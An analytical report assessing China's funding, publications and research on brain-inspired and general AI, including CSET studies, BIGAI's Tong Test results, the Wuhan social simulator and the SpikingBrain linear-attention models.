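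The Huairou figure covers both research and construction. Huairou Science City's *The Transdisciplinary Platform of Brain Functional Connectome and Brain-inspired Intelligence* (2024) gives 360.58 million yuan as the total investment in a platform that includes a 32,379-square-metre building. The platform will have equipment for mapping brains, a simulator of brain functions and robots on which to test the results. This is a real commitment, but the total is a poor guide to the annual research budget because it includes a building that will last for decades.

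The figure for private funding is the hardest to use. 冀 takes it from a 2026 "blue book" on China's future industries and says only that total investment and financing has passed 3 billion yuan. 冀 gives no starting date or list of companies, so the total could cover a single year or a decade.

### Comparison with American public funding

The American BRAIN Initiative will receive $429 million in the 2026 financial year, a third more than the year before, according to *BRAIN Initiative Surges 33% to $429M as Cures Act Funding Kicks In* (Cummings, 2026). That is 3 billion yuan at about 7 yuan to the dollar, nearly as much as China's 2021 funding round offered over five years. American annual funding is therefore a little under five times China's, or three times if the reported Chinese budget of 5 billion yuan is right.

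Neither ratio covers all neuroscience spending in the two countries. The American institute that houses most of the initiative has its own budget of $2.8 billion, while CEBSIT and other Chinese institutes receive money outside the China Brain Project. Scientists' salaries are also lower in China, so the same amount of money buys more research there. Even so, the available numbers give no reason to think China outspends the United States on brain science. Neuromorphic computing is harder to compare because American funding is spread across defence, energy and science agencies, and China has not disclosed the budget of its chip project.

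### Comparison with spending on language models

In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. That is roughly a thousand times the 120 million yuan a year that the 2021 brain round probably provided for brain-inspired computing and interfaces.

A fairer estimate would add the private investment and the cost of the Huairou platform, both spread over five years, to the 120 million. The total is about 790 million yuan a year, or 0.6 per cent of Alibaba's figure. The undisclosed chip project would need to spend nearly 480 million yuan a year to bring the total up to 1 per cent.

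If every doubtful assumption is made in favour of brain-inspired research, the annual total rises to about 4.4 billion yuan, or 3.5 per cent of Alibaba's. This assumes that investors put in the whole 3 billion yuan in one year, that the Academy paid for Huairou in the same year, and that everything in the 2021 brain round and the two mixed programmes was brain-inspired.

Alibaba's figure is a promise, it includes ordinary cloud computing, and much of the equipment will serve customers instead of researchers. If only half of the money is for AI, all of these percentages double. But the figure leaves out every other Chinese technology company, and including them would lower the percentages. Military spending on brain-inspired work is unknown. Brain-inspired research most likely accounts for less than 1 per cent of China's AI effort, and an estimate above a few per cent is hard to justify.

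Li's group also used much less computing power than developers of leading models. It trained its models on 512 Chinese-made accelerators, at least 20 times fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips those developers use.

Hannas gave The Washington Times a very different estimate, saying that 30 to 40 per cent of the Chinese government's spending on efforts to reach AGI may go to alternatives to large models. This doesn't contradict the estimate above, because it covers only government money, and most spending on language models comes from companies. "Alternatives" is also a wider category that includes embodied AI. The method is weak because Hannas counted funding items in government documents for 2024 and 2025, not yuan, so an 800,000-yuan grant counts as much as a 51-million-yuan project.

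The estimate is plausible for central research grants, though. The main AI programme offered 534 million yuan in 2021 and 472 million in 2022. The estimated 590 million for brain-inspired computing and interfaces in 2021 is 37 per cent of the total for all three calls. Counting only the six computing directions lowers the share to 23 per cent. However, these are only three calls, and they exclude state spending on computing centres and on institutes that train large models, such as the Beijing Academy of AI.

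## What do scientific publications show, and what can they not show?

Scientific papers are the easiest part of China's research for outsiders to check, because they include names, institutions and dates. CSET published five studies of these papers between 2020 and 2025. Together, the studies are good evidence that capable groups at China's leading institutions work on brain-inspired and general AI. They are much weaker evidence of how big that effort is, because none compares it with all Chinese AI research or with American papers on the same subjects.

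Four of the five studies used CSET's "merged corpus", which combines international databases such as Web of Science and arXiv with CNKI, a commercial database of Chinese journals. The 2020 study used CNKI alone.

| Published | Subject | Papers from | What CSET kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2020 | Brain-inspired AI | 2010–2019 | 561 papers |
| July 2022 | Advanced AI | No fixed period | A list of about 30 organisations |
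| July 2023 | AI that imitates human thinking | 2018–2022 | 850 papers |
| March 2024 | Brain-computer interfaces beyond medicine | 2020–2023 | 663 papers and 114 patents |
| Jan 2025 | Problems with language models | 2021 onwards | 63 papers, 24 of them listed |

### The jump in 2016

For the 2020 study, Hannas and colleagues searched Chinese-language journals for terms such as 类脑智能 (brain-inspired intelligence), 脉冲神经 (part of the term for a spiking neural network) and "neuromorphic architecture". They also searched for terms related to brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces. The first search returned about 22,000 documents, which they narrowed to papers focused on one of the three subjects.

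| Papers per year | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI | 8 | 58 | 102 | 80 | 112 |
| Brain mapping | 64 | 80 | 105 | 84 | 79 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | 53 | 78 | 67 | 96 | 112 |

Hannas and colleagues took the jump in 2016 as support for their view that China began an accelerated effort that year to merge AI and neuroscience. But the State Council's major project of 2016 also gave scientists a new reason to use the phrase "brain-inspired". Because papers take months to research and publish, many that appeared in 2016 must have described work already under way. Jennifer Wang, the neuroscientist who assessed the field for the study, wrote that the more provincial institutes "were happy to take the extra funding in 2016" and carried on with their existing research. She also saw a core of genuinely interested scientists, mostly in Beijing and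 Shanghai, who kept the work going.

Interest was growing outside China too. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) finds that the number of papers on spiking networks worldwide rose markedly from about 2016. Some of the rise in China may therefore have had little to do with Chinese policy.

Brain-inspired papers nearly doubled between 2015 and 2019, growing faster than the AI output of China's leading institutions. CSET's 2022 study lists the 20 institutions that published the most AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020, and their combined output was 47 per cent higher than in 2015. But almost all of the growth in brain-inspired papers came in 2016, and they increased by only 10 per cent from 2016 to 2019. The numbers were also small. The 2020 study found 112 brain-inspired papers for the whole country in 2019, while the University of the Chinese Academy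 of Sciences alone published 1,316 AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020. The true number of brain-inspired papers was certainly higher, because the 2020 study used a deliberately narrow keyword list and left out everything in English, the language in which Chinese scientists publish much of their best work.

Hannas and colleagues then used the papers' keywords to see whether they dealt with hard problems, such as learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. They placed 352 of the 561 papers in at least one of ten categories of such problems. They concluded that the Chinese programme was addressing these problems "or at least appreciates" them. The weaker claim is safer because keywords show what a paper is about, not whether its method works. They found no sign in the literature of a breakthrough in any key area.

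### The survey of scientists

For the 2020 study, Hannas and colleagues also invited nearly 850 Chinese researchers to take an online survey. They received 49 complete replies, 24 from specialists in brain-inspired AI and 25 from others in AI or neuroscience. The reminders went out during the Spring Festival holiday, and the survey coincided with the first weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak.

Of those who replied, 74 per cent thought brain-inspired AI would one day lead to AI that equals or surpasses people. Most of them expected it to take more than ten years. The figure was 83 per cent among specialists (20 of 24) and 64 per cent among the rest (16 of 25), but both groups were small. Scientists who believed in the field probably had more reason to reply, so the 74 per cent can't be taken as the view of Chinese researchers in general.

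Only 16 per cent of the experts surveyed saw a lack of money as an obstacle, while 92 per cent cited inadequate basic research. About 84 per cent expected brain-inspired AI to have more impact over the next five years than competing approaches. Language models had far more impact, so these experts predicted even the near future of their own field poorly.

### Studies that followed people and institutions

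The 2022 study mainly tested how to monitor Chinese AI. Hannas and colleagues described the work of some 30 organisations and drew up a bilingual list of keywords, which includes "spiking neural network" but also words as general as "parameter" and "imagination". Their main finding was that Chinese groups were pursuing general AI by three routes: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired research and brain-computer interfaces. They said they had not assessed China's future capabilities relative to other countries.

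Publication counts can easily mislead. Wuhan University's School of Information Management published 1,249 AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020, the second-highest total in the country. One study describes this as a surprise and as an early sign, previously missed, that Wuhan was becoming a centre for general AI. But the school had already ranked first in 2015, with 1,037 papers, and it could write a great deal about using AI to organise documents without trying to build general AI. The study's better evidence is that an AI computing centre opened in Wuhan in 2021, and the Institute of Automation used it for a model that combines text, images and sound.

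The next study, *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), is the largest. CSET searched for papers in a dozen areas, including memory, reasoning, robotics and neuromorphic hardware, and then for other papers by the same authors. It also searched for work by scientists it knew from earlier research and checked the websites of Chinese AI institutes. It found 850 papers that an expert considered steps towards general AI. These papers had 1,760 Chinese authors, 245 of whom had written more than one of them. CSET concluded that Chinese claims to be working towards general AI are genuine and that the research has a broad base of talent.

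The first conclusion is sound, because 850 papers are more than enough to show that the work exists. However, CSET also treated the appearance of familiar scientists in the collection as confirmation of its earlier findings, which is partly circular because the team had searched for them. Its definition was also broad enough to include ordinary machine learning aimed at a human mental skill, even if the method had nothing to do with the brain. The team discarded thousands of routine papers on subjects such as self-driving cars and face recognition. That was reasonable for its purpose, but it means the 850 papers can't show what share of Chinese AI research is advanced.

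CSET's figure for Beijing is probably too high. CSET attributes 587 papers, or 70 per cent of the total, to five institutions in the city. But 587 is the sum of the five institutions' separate totals, so a paper by authors from two of them counts twice. This probably affects many papers, because the Institute of Automation and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences share senior staff. Xu Bo, for example, directs the institute and is dean of the university's AI school.

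*Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024) selected its papers more carefully. A search for "brain-computer interface" in Chinese and English found 1,562 papers with a Chinese affiliation. Two experts separately judged whether each paper showed a current or potential use for improving healthy people's abilities, and both said yes for only 106. The team added 35 papers from other sources, then followed authors and references until it had 663. About four-fifths of the final collection therefore came from this last step, which finds connected research groups well but can miss isolated ones.

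Tianjin University was the first author's institution on 95 papers, the most of any, followed by Shanghai Jiao Tong University with 55 and Tsinghua with 52. About 84 per cent of the papers came from Chinese institutions working without foreign partners. Most of the work used electrodes on the scalp, and a surprising amount of it was aimed at detecting emotions. The study describes Chinese research as comparable in sophistication to American and British work, which is the opinion of two experts in the field. Their opinion deserves some weight, but they did not review a matching set of American or British papers in the same way. One of them, the Georgetown neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber, considered the papers on flying drones with scalp electrodes "gimmicks at this point", because ordinary hand controls work much better.

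### The 78 papers on language models

The January 2025 study is the one people are most likely to cite as proof that China is looking beyond language models. CSET wanted to know whether the public doubts of senior Chinese scientists also appeared in their research. It searched the merged corpus for papers since 2021 that had mainly Chinese authors and contained both a term for general AI and a term for language models, such as "GPT" or 大语言模型. It found about 35 papers this way and another 43 through a web search, mostly of Chinese institutes' sites.

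The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert read the remaining 63 and picked 24 as examples of Chinese research on the problems that keep language models from becoming general AI. Because the 24 were chosen as examples, their share of the 63 or the 78 can't be used to estimate what share of Chinese scientists doubt language models.

The list does show that senior scientists publish research on these problems, as well as criticizing language models in interviews. Zhu Songchun is an author of six of the papers, and Zeng Yi, who builds spiking networks at the Institute of Automation, is an author of two. Xu Bo, Tang Jie of Tsinghua and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, also appear. Peking University appears in 18 author affiliations, Tsinghua in 11 and Zhu's institute in ten. Some of the work was published in leading journals, including *Science Advances* and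 *PNAS*.

Far fewer of the papers offer an alternative. Half of the 24 titles are about language models. Several describe ways to improve them, such as cheaper fine-tuning or better prompts, and others test their reasoning or survey their mistakes. In one, an economist welcomes ChatGPT as the start of a new kind of social science. Tang, who founded Zhipu, one of China's main language-model companies, wrote about steering the text a language model writes. Only three titles contain the words "brain-inspired". Researchers at any American laboratory trying to reduce their model's errors could write papers that pass the same test.

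The collection can't show how large the Chinese effort is either, because CSET did not count all Chinese papers on language models. The 63 papers in the collection would be a substantial minority of 500 but a tiny fraction of 20,000. The collection also can't show growth, because CSET gives only one total for the whole period, and a search for papers that mention both general AI and language models would find more each year simply because language models became popular. CSET did not run the search for American authors, whose list might well be longer, since the same study quotes several Western critics of language models.

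Researchers could fairly easily run a better test. They would run identical searches for both countries, divide the number of results for each year by the total number of papers on language models that year, and ask experts to classify a random sample without seeing where the authors work.

### Comparisons with the United States

The worldwide counts of spiking-network papers don't separate countries, so they don't show whether China or the United States publishes more, or whose papers other scientists cite more. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) directly compares the two countries on brain-computer interfaces, one of the 74 technologies it tracks by counting the most-cited tenth of papers over five years. ASPI (2024) divides the credit for each paper among its authors and then among each author's institutions, which avoids the double counting in CSET's figure for Beijing.

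China leads in 69 of 74 technologies in the 2026 update of *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, published in The Strategist. The update moves brain-computer interfaces into the group of technologies that ASPI considers at high risk of a Chinese monopoly. A technology gets this rating when the leading country publishes more than three times as many highly cited papers as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions. This is strong evidence that China now does a great deal of brain-computer interface research that other scientists find useful.

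The result depends heavily on where ASPI draws the boundary between fields. The previous edition, The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), put the United States ahead in neuroprosthetics, meaning devices that replace or restore functions of the nervous system. The top seven institutions were all American, and none of the top ten was Chinese. Yet an implant that lets a paralysed person move a robotic arm could belong to either field. The same article names two American companies and one Australian company as world leaders in brain-computer interfaces.

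Natural language processing has a similar gap between papers and products. China overtook the United States in highly cited papers in the field in the 2026 update, but American companies still build the strongest language models. An expert quoted in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* notes that highly cited papers do not necessarily lead to good engineering or commercial success, and gives aircraft engines as an example. ASPI presents the tracker as a measure of research performance and a clue to future capability.

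China's scientific output has grown overall, which also makes an increase in any one subject less remarkable. According to The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, the country's share of research output across the 74 technologies rose from 13 per cent in 2005 to nearly 40 per cent. Chinese papers on almost any of these subjects would have multiplied over that time, even if scientists had not prioritised it.

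### Papers nobody needed and work nobody published

Some errors make the Chinese effort look bigger than it is. For years many Chinese universities paid bonuses for papers in indexed journals, until the education and science ministries told them to stop in 2020. The bonuses encouraged scientists to split results into several papers and to publish weak ones. CSET's 2023 study mentions that poor and fake scholarship was a problem in China for decades. Counting citations gives some protection against this, but researchers in a large community also have more colleagues to cite their work.

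Other errors make China's research effort look smaller than it is. CSET acknowledges that countries rarely publish their strategic research, and its team could not read the full text of Chinese dissertations, which seemed from their titles to be more relevant than the journal articles. The 2024 study deliberately left out military uses of brain-computer interfaces. Even so, 24 of the papers it examined had a first author from the National University of Defense Technology, so the armed forces do not keep all their work in the field secret.

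The largest gap in the published record is research done by companies. Most of the money in Chinese AI is in companies, and a company that finds a cheaper way to train a model has good reason to keep it secret. Publication counts therefore give universities and state institutes, where most brain-inspired research takes place, more weight than their share of the money. They also skew comparisons between countries, because the leading American laboratories keep many of their methods secret, while several of their Chinese rivals publish theirs along with their open-weight models.

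## Why do leading Chinese scientists want alternatives to language models?

Most of the Chinese scientists known for criticising language models don't want to give them up, and some build them. They doubt that more data and computing alone will lead to general AI, but they disagree about what is missing. The main exceptions are Zhu Songchun and Zeng Yi, who want to start from a different design. CSET collected these scientists' main statements for its January 2025 study, so the statements refer to models from 2024 and earlier.

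### What each scientist objects to

Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded the language-model company Zhipu, is the closest to the mainstream. He thinks the scaling law, the regular improvement that comes from more data and computing, "still has a long way to go". But he doesn't think it guarantees general AI, and he argues that a model would need to be embodied in the world to reach human level. He also expects brain research to suggest better designs, though a machine need not work like a brain. Despite these doubts, he still works in the industry. In January 2026 he gave a keynote at a frontier AI summit hosted by Tsinghua and Zhipu, which had recently gone public, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

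Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of AI, names three paths to general AI: models trained on big data, embodied models that learn by trial and error, and emulation of the brain. He wants to combine them. Like Tang, he expects scaling to keep working. But he objects that language models learn from a fixed collection of data, while an intelligent system also has to process input from several senses at once, in real time.

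Xu Bo of the Institute of Automation and the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo are more concerned with how networks learn. Ordinary networks use backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to correct every weight. This takes a lot of computing, and most neuroscientists doubt that brains do it. Xu and Poo suggest rules closer to biology. In one, a connection grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after, so the rule needs only local information to adjust each connection. They also want to improve language models rather than abandon them, and think that a body and an environment would help the models develop towards general AI.

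Zeng Yi, who works at the same institute as Xu, is building a general AI platform from spiking networks. His team makes the much stronger claim that people can achieve "truly meaningful and beneficial" AI only by copying the brain's structure and mechanisms and the laws of evolution. No experiment could settle this claim, because it depends on what counts as meaningful.

Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, gave the most testable list of faults. He said that language models need too much data and computing power, lose old knowledge when trained on something new, reason poorly and can't detect their own errors. CSET says critics elsewhere make similar complaints because researchers everywhere face the same problems.

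Zhu rejects the whole approach, saying that enlarging existing models cannot produce general AI. He has compared China's work on them to climbing Everest when the goal is the Moon. He still held this view in July 2026, according to *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (晓静, 2026), an interview from the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Zhu accepted that language models had become better at conversation and using tools, and that they are useful for writing and programming. But he compared scaling to giving a student piles of exam papers in advance, which doesn't teach the student how to think.

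As 晓静 points out, both sides have interests at stake. Tang's company sells language models, and Zhu founded the Beijing Institute for General AI (BIGAI) on the premise that they are a dead end. Yet 通芯智能, a chip company Zhu initiated, wants a single "native AGI" design to run large models in the cloud as well as robots. In November 2026 it announced that it had raised several hundred million yuan from investors including BIGAI, according to *朱松纯联手海光四代架构负责人创业，通芯智能获数亿元融资，主打原生AGI芯片架构* (王, 2026). It will spend most of the money on design work before making a first chip.

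### Small data, big tasks

Zhu sums up his alternative as "small data, big tasks". A language model learns from trillions of words, but its basic training task is only to predict the next word. Zhu wants an agent that learns from a few examples and can still handle the unlimited range of tasks, some of them self-chosen, that he expects of general AI.

An agent with so little data needs more built-in structure. Zhu divides this structure into three parts, called C, U and V. C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions. U covers abilities such as perception, language and movement. V is a system of values that gives the agent reasons to act.

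*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, explains how values are supposed to produce behaviour. For example, a hungry monkey sees bananas two metres up. Hunger gives it a goal, and because gravity stops it from jumping that high, it climbs the tree. In the same way, a household robot that values tidiness would, without being asked, notice a messy table, decide to clean it and work out how to stack the plates.

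By "value", Peng and colleagues mean lasting preferences that don't depend on the task, such as preferring cooperation to competition. The word has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, where it is the total reward an agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps behaving in a certain way. Their approach differs less from language models than it may seem, because they accept that an agent could learn its values from people's preferences, a method language-model developers already use in post-training.

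Peng and colleagues say the agent's values should be those of human society, not of particular people or organisations, and they want a separate system to restrain the agent. BIGAI's brochure, published by the World Robot Conference, says Chinese values come closer to the ultimate ethics of human civilisation. CSET expects the built-in values to be those of the Communist Party, which would make such an AI easier for the state to control than a language model. That is a reasonable worry about a state-backed institute, but it is CSET's inference. The value scale in Peng and colleagues' paper runs from survival needs through emotional and social values to the good of the group, and doesn't mention the Party.

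### How the Tong Test works

The Tong Test, named after the Chinese word for "general", is meant to measure progress towards this kind of AI. Peng and colleagues argue that no fixed list of tasks can do so, because if 100 tasks don't make a system general, 101 won't either. Their platform therefore generates tasks in a simulated world. They define a task as a pair

T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ = { s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, …, k }

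Here s is a complete state of the simulated world, each fᵢ measures one feature of it, and tᵢ is the value that feature must have. Suppose the only feature is how full a cup is. Then φ_initial contains every possible state in which the cup is empty, and φ_target every state in which it is full. The agent succeeds if it reaches any state in φ_target, no matter where the chairs are. The platform can produce endless new tasks by changing the features and their values, which makes it hard to memorise the answers. But success on these household tasks, however many there are, doesn't show that an agent could cope outside the home.

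The test measures five abilities (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning) as well as values, each on five levels. The team based the ability levels partly on the milestones of child development. An agent's level in each of the six dimensions is that of the hardest task it can complete, so its result is six numbers. Cleaning a table, for example, might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in motor skills and cognition.

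Testers examine an agent's values by giving it no instructions. They might leave a cup at the edge of a table and see whether the agent moves it to safety. This is the most original part of the test, because most AI evaluations tell the system what to do. The result could still mislead, since a programmer could write a rule about cups near edges.

### What BIGAI has tested

The 2024 paper proposed the test and described a prototype. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then tested 17 models that handle both text and images on eight household tasks. At each step, a model received pictures of the simulated room and a written list of the objects in view, with their colours and positions. It replied with a command from a fixed set, such as moving to an object and picking it up. The team did not train the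 models for the tasks.

| Task | Best score out of 100 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | 69.06 | GPT-5 |
| Counting objects | 54.00 | o3 |
| Setting tables | 28.68 | GPT-5 |
| Tidying rooms | 23.22 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Building blocks | 12.50 | Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro |
| Packing luggage | 12.38 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 8.00 | Grok 3 |
| Understanding buttons | 5.00 | Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro |

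Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall average, 24.53. Without gifts and counting, its average would have been about 13. These results support the view that the language models of 2025 were poor at arranging things in space, even when given a written list of where everything was. But some of the difficulty may have come from controlling a simulated body through unfamiliar commands, with no practice.

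The gap between language models and people is much smaller in BIGAI's other public ranking. BIGAI's *General Testing* includes a test in which a program generates tasks to suit each new simulated room. People scored 74.74 and OpenAI's o3 scored 67.70, about 90% of the human score. The gap therefore depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. This result also makes Zhu's remark to 晓静 that all large models hand in a "blank paper" on social intelligence look exaggerated. Even on the harder test, the best models scored between 12 and 29 on the three tasks the team classed as social.

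Both rankings are out of date. In late November 2026, the top five in BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* were all models from 2025. BIGAI also describes tests of autonomy and values, but both public rankings cover tasks set by someone else. There is therefore no published comparison for the parts of the programme that differ most from language models.

There is even less evidence about Tong Tong, the institute's own agent. Global Times (2025) reported in March that version 2.0 had the cognitive abilities of a child of five or six, up from two or three the year before. Version 3.0 followed in March 2026 with improvements in spatial, cognitive and social intelligence, along with Tong Brain (通脑), software for connecting such agents to robots. In July 2026, 晓静 also put some of Tong Tong's abilities at the level of a five- or six-year-old, and said that this was the team's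 own measure.

Zhang and colleagues' table of results can't be used to check the claim because it doesn't include Tong Tong or any children. BIGAI built the agent, the simulator and the test, and an agent developed in a simulator has an advantage over models that are new to it. Passing a five-year-old's test also doesn't show that Tong Tong has a five-year-old's other abilities, such as learning a new game in an unfamiliar house. An independent group could settle much of this by running Tong Tong and current language models on new tasks in a simulator that neither had used before.

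### The Wuhan pilot

Zhu's ideas are also part of a much larger project in Wuhan. Hannas and colleagues describe two main efforts there, both in the East Lake high-tech zone. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced a general AI platform for local industry, science and business. In November 2022 a group led by Peking University set up an institute to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which AI agents represent people. Wu Zhiqiang, formerly a professor in Ohio, runs the institute, and Zhu is its chief scientist.

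| Part | Reported as working | Planned or only claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing centres | AI centre since May 2021, with 400 petaflops by September 2024; supercomputing centre since November 2022 | 30,000 petaflops across the city in 2025 |
| Industrial platform | Zidong Taichu, a large model for several kinds of data; about 300 companies using the AI centre by September 2024 | Growth into general AI through use in the city |
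| Social simulator | Version 1.0 by October 2024 | Accurate forecasts of the long-term effects of social policies |
| Expansion | Nothing documented | The rest of Hubei province, then the whole country |

The computing centres are the best-documented part, and the supercomputing centre came first on one test and second on another in an international ranking in November 2024. The evidence for the simulator comes from its builders. Wu said in June 2024 that the basic platform was complete, and Zhu referred to version 1.0 that October. Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at BIGAI, said in March 2025 that the simulator models a society of millions and accurately works out how that society behaves. Hannas and colleagues cite no study that compares the simulator's forecasts with later events.

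Zhu wants officials to use the simulator to issue early warnings and monitor people's movements in very large cities. This is a serious concern for privacy and political freedom, regardless of any connection to general AI. Hannas and colleagues expect the system to become more intelligent by interacting with the city and eventually become general AI. The developers hope for this too, but nobody has published a test showing that any model in Wuhan became more capable this way.

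Some of the evidence for a national programme is also weak. Hannas and colleagues treat a 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation that the state backs the simulator. In the passage they quote, the foundation asks for realistic simulations with many agents but doesn't mention Wuhan or this project. They also quote the slogan of the institute that developed Zidong Taichu, "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country", but many provincial institutes could use a similar slogan. Hannas and colleagues nonetheless told American officials that the system would move through Hubei and was intended to spread across China, according to The Washington Times.

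Wuhan's role seems likely to be more modest. In 新京报's *直击WAIC｜朱松纯：中国要走出一条自主AGI发展之路* (2026), Zhu listed Wuhan, Xi'an and the Chengdu–Chongqing area as places to try out new technology, while Beijing concentrates on basic theory. The industrial half of the Wuhan project also depends on a large generative model, so the pilot is only partly an alternative to the mainstream approach.

### Embodied AI as a route to general AI

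The argument for giving AI a body is that a language model knows words mainly through their relations to other words, whereas a robot that reaches for a cup finds out at once whether the cup is there. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) suggests that embodied systems should invent fewer facts, learn about emotions by dealing with people, collect new data as they work and share what they learn with other machines. These advantages are theoretical. Much of the training takes place in simulators, which have errors, and Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how well skills learned there carry over to the real world.

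Chinese work on embodied intelligence has grown. The premier's annual work report mentioned the field for the first time in March 2025. Robot innovation centres have opened in nine cities, and eight leading universities plan to offer degrees in embodied intelligence. The number of Chinese papers on the subject began to rise steadily in 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua produced the most, 43 between January 2022 and September 2025, followed by Peking University with 26. China Unicom, a state telecommunications group, was the only company among the 25 most prolific institutions.

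Hannas and colleagues call this "a path to AGI" in their subtitle, and many of the scientists they quote agree. The government's reasons are more practical. Analysts at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, list economic growth, economic and military power, and "possibly" general AI among the benefits that policymakers see. Hannas and colleagues say that embodiment won't automatically lead to general AI and that the research may simply produce more useful robots.

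Embodied AI often builds on language models, too. In 2023 China's industry ministry called for humanoid robots with a "brain" based on large models, and Beijing's robot centre uses such models to plan tasks. Yao Qizhi, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has described embodied general AI as the next step for language models. Poo says that a language model can serve as a robot's brain. If they are right, companies that are good at language models will have an advantage in embodied AI.

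### Which objections still hold

According to CSET, Zhu rejected language models partly because he thought they "lack causal and mathematical reasoning capabilities". He was wrong about mathematics. In 2026, models built on language-model methods proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. CSET had also argued that better prompting could not make up for lacking a core "reasoning engine", but the proofs show that a model can reason at a very high level without a separate module for it.

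The proofs are weaker evidence against Zhu's narrower claim that making models bigger isn't enough, because developers also used reinforcement learning to teach their models to reason. In the July interview, he emphasised other things he thinks language models lack, including a stable picture of the world, goals of their own and an understanding of other people's intentions.

The complaint about energy concerns how much language models use, so a proof can't refute it. Epoch AI estimates that computing needs fall each year, which makes the complaint less pressing, although total energy use can still rise if developers use the savings to train larger models. The critics' case depends on whether a brain-like system can do the same work with less energy.

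Continual learning is a separate problem. Training a network on new material changes its weights, which can damage what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A model can prove a theorem without changing its weights, so success in mathematics is little evidence that it can keep learning. Xu co-wrote a 2023 paper on a brain-inspired algorithm that reduces forgetting in both spiking and ordinary networks. If the algorithm works on a large scale, language-model developers could use it too. The critics would then have been right about the problem without having found a rival to language models.

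The objection about physical skill is the strongest. At a conference in June 2026, Wang Zhongyuan of the Beijing Academy of AI said that robots still adapted poorly to new settings and could not handle enough different tasks, according to the newspaper 中国证券报 (2026). He expected widespread use in homes to take a long time, partly because of safety and battery life, problems that better AI can only partly solve. Wang thought the main thing missing was a general "world model", which predicts how a physical situation will change. The academy released a first version of one at the conference.

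## What have brain-inspired language models achieved?

The main Chinese example is SpikingBrain (瞬悉), a family of models from the Institute of Automation in Beijing. Its developers modified ordinary Alibaba language models to begin answering very long prompts much sooner, with some loss of accuracy. The speed comes from forms of attention that need less computation, which several companies use without trying to imitate the brain. The developers added spikes to save energy, but the evidence for that saving comes from estimates and simulated circuits.

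The idea dates from 2023. According to 赵, Li Guoqi had noticed that a language model handles text in parallel during training but produces its answer one word at a time. Li compared this with the brain, which keeps updating its memory and lets old details fade. The group that built the models has an average age of 24, and its students had almost no experience with models of 7 billion weights or more.

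### Full and linear attention

For every token, each attention layer calculates three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then mixes their values according to how well they match. In full attention, the output for token t is

o_t = Σ exp(q_t · k_s) v_s / Σ exp(q_t · k_s)

where both sums run over every token s from the first up to t. The exponential turns each match into a positive weight and favours the best ones, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The model has to keep every key and value in memory while it writes its answer.

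Linear attention leaves out the exponential and the division. That makes it possible to rearrange the sum:

o_t = q_t S_t, where S_t = S_{t−1} + k_tᵀ v_t

S_t is the fixed-size summary of the earlier text. Suppose each list contains only one number. Two tokens have keys 1 and 3 and values 5 and 4, and the query is 2. Multiplying the query by each token's key and value and adding the results gives (2 × 1) × 5 + (2 × 3) × 4 = 34. Combining the keys and values first gives a summary of 1 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 17, and 2 × 17 is also 34. The model can therefore discard the two tokens and keep only the 17. But many other pairs of tokens would also have produced 17, which is why linear attention can lose exact details.

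The table shows how the amount of arithmetic grows for lists of 128 numbers. At that length, updating and reading the summary takes about as much arithmetic as comparing the current token with 128 others.

| Prompt length in tokens | Full attention (comparisons) | Linear attention (equivalent comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 128,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,001,000 | 256,000 |
| 4,000 | 8,002,000 | 512,000 |

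With linear attention, doubling the prompt's length only doubles the work. At 4 million tokens, full attention would need about 8 trillion comparisons, more than 15,000 times the work of linear attention. Real speed-ups are far smaller because a model also does many other calculations that grow only in proportion to the prompt's length.

### SpikingBrain 1.0

In *SpikingBrain* (September 2025), Pan, Feng and colleagues presented two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 76 billion. They made both from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight Alibaba model.

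The 7B model alternates linear-attention layers with sliding-window attention layers, which apply the full attention formula but only to the latest 4,096 tokens. No layer can retrieve the exact wording of older text.

The 76B model runs linear and sliding-window attention side by side in most layers, and pairs linear attention with full attention in four of its 28 layers. It is also a "mixture of experts". In most layers, Pan and colleagues copied the part that processes each token separately, making 16 "experts" and one shared expert. A small router sends each token to one of the 16, in addition to the shared expert, so the model uses only about 12 billion of its 76 billion weights for any one token.

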